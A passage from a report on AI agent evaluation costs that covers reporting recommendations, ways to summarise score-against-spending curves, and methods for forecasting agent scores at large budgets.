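They also now view repeated attempts more favorably. They once called them scientifically meaningless, but now recommend reporting what many attempts achieve. The two positions are compatible, because an evaluator could reasonably report the results of 50 attempts as evidence of what an agent can produce for a given sum, while discounting them as evidence of a clever design.

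### Expensive results as early warning

The best reason to fund expensive demonstrations is that they may show what agents will soon be able to do cheaply. CRUX aims to document abilities "even if they are currently costly", so that institutions have time to prepare. Its researchers told Apple about the app experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

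Past price trends support this. If prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as described earlier, a $20,000 compiler would cost $200 to $800 in two years. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code with Opus 4.1 solved 42% of the tasks for $332. With Opus 4.5, released only about three months later, it solved 78% for $87. Most of that saving came from Anthropic's lower prices, since Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token.

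The forecast is weaker for a single demonstration than for a benchmark score, because one success is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. At 95% confidence, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. At that rate, the expected cost per success would be 20 times the cost of a run, or about $20,000 for the app instead of $1,000. Even so, if costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the decline would offset that difference in under two years, so a low success rate might delay the warning without making it false.

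What a demonstration produces can also be less useful than it first appears. Users of Carlini's compiler complained that it failed on a standard beginner's program without extra setup. A Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular web framework, for about $1,100 in model fees, and later reviews found lasting security problems. If a $20,000 demonstration produced something nobody could use, lowering its cost wouldn't make it useful.

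Cheaper tokens don't remove some obstacles. In the app experiment, the agent couldn't get past Apple's two-factor login by itself, and Apple required a person to set up the developer account. Building and submitting the app cost $25, which was already too little to deter a spammer, so Apple's controls probably matter more than any future price cut.

Agents may fail even with a large budget. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

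Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. They did all the engineering without help but dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures.

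A budget of $30,000 would hardly have helped agents that couldn't find a use for $3,000. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Its models date from mid-2026, and later ones may do better. But it shows that a generous budget doesn't always uncover a hidden ability, and that evaluators need to report an agent's spending as well as its budget.

### What a direct test would need

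None of these studies tests the objection itself. CORE-Bench compared scaffolds that nobody had tuned for cost, its 2024 experiment changed a spending limit, and CRUX had no cheaper agent for comparison.

A direct test would give two teams the same model, the same set of tasks and the same development time. One team would build the most accurate agent it could, and the other would optimize for accuracy and cost together. Both agents would then attempt new tasks at a range of budgets, from a few cents to far more than anyone normally spends. If the cost-tuned agent stopped improving at a lower score, the gap would show how much that score understated what the model can do. Researchers would also have to ask readers what they concluded from the published scores, since the objection depends on people mistaking a cheap agent's result for the limit of what is possible.

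The joint-optimization experiments described earlier provide only weak evidence on this question. The final agent in *Efficient Agents* scored about eight points below the same team's best result from changing a single component, though luck may explain part of the gap. Neither that study nor the HotPotQA experiment tested how well its cheap design could perform with a large budget.

We can't yet settle the question from the field's history either, because researchers have had little pressure to give up accuracy for a lower price. Few leaderboards require a cost figure, and AI companies still lead their announcements with accuracy.

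## What should a cost-aware evaluation report contain?

A good report gives an agent's score at several levels of spending, plus the records readers need to check and reuse the costs. No single set of published recommendations covers all of this. Summarizing the curve of score against spending as one number can change which agent looks better, so evaluators should also publish the points on the curve. The largest budget tested is the main expense, and nobody has yet shown that cheap runs can reliably predict the result of a long one.

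### Four sets of recommendations

The simplest recommendation is Brown's, which is to plot performance against tokens, cost or time. Brown also proposes that preparedness frameworks, the rules AI companies use to judge dangerous abilities, account for how much computing power people could realistically use.

McFadyen and colleagues ask for the same curve, measured with the same procedure and budgets for every model. They also want evaluators to state the test's rules, such as whether the agent may resubmit an answer. Where possible, evaluators should say whether a gain came from solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, or solving them with less computation.

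Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi focus more on the record of each run. They began their audit after finding two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which one to cite. Their template has fields for input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, running time, dollar cost and the source of the prices. It has no field for cached tokens, so an evaluator could fill in every cost field and readers still couldn't reprice a run that mostly reread cached text.

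In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that a correct final answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned well. Even for a plain accuracy score, they want researchers to state the prompt format, the temperature, the number of attempts, the token limit and any tools. They also encourage researchers to measure accuracy at several token or step limits, which produces nearly the same curve Brown wants.

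### What to report

The list below combines these recommendations with the problems found in earlier evaluations.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Input, cached and output tokens, listed separately | To recalculate the cost when prices change |
| Dollar cost, with the date and source of the prices | To compare agents as a buyer would, and to see whether the figure is old |
| Model and scaffold versions, and the date of the run | Providers sometimes change the model behind a name |
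| Stopping rule, and how many runs reached the limit | To tell a failed attempt from an interrupted one |
| Number of attempts, and how they produced the score | One attempt and the best of 50 are different achievements |
| Cost of failed runs, separate from successful ones | Users pay for failures too |
| Feedback the agent received | A user may have no way to tell the agent that its answer is wrong |
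| Whether the score was still rising at the limit | To know whether the score is only a minimum |

Readers need both token counts and dollar costs because the two can give different impressions of efficiency. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies agents on CORE-Bench, which the HAL team declared solved. It reports all three kinds of token and the dollar cost at the time of each run. Token use and dollar cost related differently to accuracy. The cost data also helped distinguish agents that all scored high. GPT-5.3-Codex at its medium setting was the most efficient in both tokens and dollars.

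A report should include the cost of failed runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs, and a success costs $1 while a failure costs $5. Reporting only the cost of successful runs would suggest that a solution costs $1, but a user would also pay for an average of one failure per success, for a total of $6 per solution.

A report should explain how it counts attempts, because an agent can submit several answers within one run or start several separate runs. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, agents got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting after three submissions on FrontierMath, but only after 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. A limit of five submissions would therefore have made little difference to scores on FrontierMath but lowered them on Humanity's Last Exam.

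A report should also state how the evaluator divided the token budget between runs, not just a total such as "10 million tokens per task". Two evaluators could use the same number of tokens on the same model and get different scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs beat one long run once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens, while on FrontierMath this happened only at 9 to 10 million tokens.

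Most of these items take little work to record. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent tools save a record at the end of each run. They suggest that leaderboards accept these records with each submission and show readers which fields are complete.

### Was the score still rising?

The last item in the list needs a definition, since almost any curve rises a little. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

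slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, the slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points, far above the one-point threshold.

This test is very sensitive on a small benchmark. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five runs of each, one extra success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 5.5 points. Evaluators should therefore report the slope's uncertainty, or at least the number of late successes.

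The number of runs that reached the limit is a useful second check. When agents received feedback, the token limit ended 13.2% of runs on Terminal-Bench without a correct answer, but only 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, so a higher token limit alone could have raised the average score by at most 13.2 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. By the slope test, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving on SWE-Bench Pro, but they had almost nothing left to gain without a change in the procedure.

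### Two agents whose curves cross

In a July 2026 note, METR describes the main ways to summarise a curve of score against spending. Two hypothetical agents, X and Y, show how much the choice of summary matters.

| Spending per task | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 55% | 75% |

The usual summary is the **score at fixed spending**. Agent X wins by 20 points at $1, the agents tie at $10, and agent Y wins by 20 points at $100. A result reported at only one of these budgets would be accurate but could mislead someone with a different budget. There can still be good reasons to choose a low budget. METR points out that if every model solves nearly everything at a high budget, a lower one separates them better.

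Another option is the **score at a plateau**, where more spending no longer helps much. X gained five points from the last tenfold increase in spending and Y gained 25, so neither has clearly reached a plateau. The evaluator can report 55% and 75% only as minimum scores.

The **spending needed for a fixed score** depends on which score the evaluator picks. The agents tie at 50%, which both reach for $10. Only Y is shown to reach 70%, at a cost of about $63 if its score rises linearly with the logarithm of cost between the last two points. The evaluator should list X's cost as "more than $100" rather than leave it blank. If X kept gaining five points per tenfold increase in spending, it would need $100,000 per task to reach 70%. It may need even more, because its gains were already shrinking.

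The evaluator can also **compare the agents with people**. Suppose a skilled person scores 0% with $1 of paid time, 20% with $10 and 80% with $100. Interpolating as before, a person needs about $32 to reach 50%, roughly three times as much as either agent. METR also uses an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. This is about $35 for X and $72 for Y, so Y does better by this measure even though the agents tied on the cost of reaching 50%. If an agent beats a person at every budget, the horizon has no finite value, but the cost ratio can still be calculated.

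Nwadike and colleagues propose another summary, the average of the scores at all the budgets tested. X and Y tie at 48.3% on this measure, which hides X's 20-point lead at $1 and Y's 20-point lead at $100. The average also depends on which budgets the evaluator includes. Without the $100 test, X would lead 45% to 35%, and without the $1 test, Y would lead 62.5% to 52.5%.

A buyer can avoid most of this by deciding what a solved task is worth, as with agents A to D earlier. Moving from X at $1 to either of the $10 agents costs $90 per extra solution, and moving from there to Y at $100 costs $360 per extra solution. Someone who values a solution at $200 should therefore choose a $10 agent. METR describes a general version of this calculation but notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability may matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

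All these summaries come from the same six numbers, so an evaluator who publishes those numbers lets each reader calculate the summary that fits their decision.

### How a logarithmic axis can mislead

Evaluators usually plot these curves on a logarithmic cost axis, where the distance from $1 to $10 is the same as from $10 to $100. Y's scores of 20%, 50% and 75% at those three costs look almost like a straight line on such a chart, even though going from 20% to 50% costs an extra $9 per task and going from 50% to 75% costs an extra $90.

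In the Forethought essay on o1 and o3 discussed earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis means spending has to grow exponentially to keep producing the same gain, even though the line looks like steady progress. Ord points out that costs also rise this way when someone retries a problem repeatedly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the curves for plain retries looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80%, much like OpenAI's curve for o1. Ord guessed that o1 was better than retrying, but outsiders couldn't tell by how much because OpenAI's chart had no numbers on the cost axis.

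Ord recommends testing old and new models at overlapping budgets and plotting one line for plain retries and another for people. The retry line serves the same purpose as the simple baselines in the HumanEval experiment. Evaluators should also show the cost values on the axis, and preferably include a table of the plotted points.

Ord is less impressed by a new model that only shifts the curve to the left, reaching every score for the same fraction of the old cost, than by one with a steeper curve or a higher plateau. That is a reasonable standard for judging a research method, but a buyer who can get the same work for a tenth of the price has good reason to care about a shift to the left.

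### Longer tasks cost people more too

Bigger tasks take more work, so Redwood Research suggests plotting an agent's cost as a fraction of the cost of having a person do the same task.

Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that would cost $100 if a person did it, and a newer agent spends $20 on a job that would cost $1,000. The newer agent spends ten times as much per task, but it still costs 2% as much as a person, so it is just as competitive. If it spent $200 instead, it would cost 20% as much as a person. If that percentage kept rising at the same rate, agents would soon cost more than people.

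By AISI's estimate, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. At constant prices, the agent's cost as a share of the person's would stay the same or fall by up to half.

Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but its charts use invented data. To check that suspicion, readers would need an estimate of how long each task takes a person, which evaluators could add to their reports. Task length doesn't explain every high cost, though. By Ord's figures, the expensive version of o3 cost about $3,000 to run on an ARC-AGI puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

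### What a curve costs

An evaluator can plot accuracy against token budget without a separate run for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each agent up to one high limit and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first reached its final score. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. Averaging over all the runs at each budget gives the whole curve, using only the runs needed for a single score at the highest budget.

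METR cautions that this shortcut assumes agents don't plan around their budget. An agent that knows it has $1 may try to answer quickly, while one with $100 may spend the first dollar reading. The curve from long runs would then understate what the agent can do for $1. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is, so an evaluator should run a few tasks with the lower limit stated in the prompt. Checking intermediate results can also be expensive if the task has no cheap automatic test.

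Running an agent at the highest budget is still expensive. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If an agent uses its whole budget, each doubling costs as much as everything spent up to then, for about the same gain as the previous doubling.

To decide where to stop raising the budget, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute no longer lets a model complete new tasks. A small group that can't afford such a budget can still publish a shorter curve and say that it was still rising at the group's budget limit.

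### Forecasting from cheap runs

Evaluators could avoid most of this expense if they could predict an agent's score at $100 from runs that cost $1. AISI is developing methods for making such predictions but lists the problem as an open question. The methods depend on whether the extra money pays for more separate attempts or a longer run.

Forecasting methods are more developed for separate attempts. Extending a line through the results of the first few attempts can still give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 80 problems and a 0.1% chance of solving each of 20 others on any attempt. On average, it solves 40 of the 100 problems with one attempt at each, 80 with ten attempts and 82 with a hundred. The curve seems to have reached a plateau, but the model would solve about 93 with a thousand attempts.

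*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) estimates how the chance of success varies between problems, rather than extending the average curve.

1. Make a limited number of attempts, giving more of them to the problems that seem hardest, because these determine how much further attempts will help.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and attempts on each problem.
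3. Use the fitted distribution to calculate the average chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

They compared the predictions with results from 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their method was at least as accurate as earlier ones for every model, sampling budget and number of attempts they tested.

The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from earlier failures within a run. An evaluator could still use it to predict the results of many separate agent runs. It also assumes that every problem has some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even when the model can't solve some of the problems.

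Longer runs are harder to forecast. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) starts from the finding that the average success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. On an individual task, however, successful runs tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate stays low until the budget reaches that range, then rises quickly. The average looks smooth because different tasks need different budgets.

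This limits what an evaluator can learn from runs with small token budgets. If a task needs about 10 million tokens, runs that stop at 1 million will nearly all fail, whether the agent was close to a solution or could never have found one. Estimates of how long the task takes a person could help, since human time partly predicts the tokens needed. But AISI reports a lot of variation around that relationship and has tested it only in cybersecurity and software.

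Extending the straight line for the average is also risky. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses Elo, the chess rating system, to compare the quality of an agent's solutions at different budgets. A 400-point lead means the odds are ten to one that the higher-rated solution is better.

A natural standard for comparison is to make ten times as many independent attempts and keep the best one, which adds exactly 400 points. This is because the best of eleven random solutions is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the eleventh. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase on average, and a straight line through the earlier results would have overestimated their scores.

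At that stage, restarting and keeping the best result would have improved the solution more than continuing the same run, provided there was a way to identify the best result. A forecast for one long run may therefore be a poor estimate of what the same money could achieve. Evaluators who publish forecasts should mark them separately from measured scores, state how the agent would spend the budget, and run a sample of tasks at the full budget to check the forecasts.
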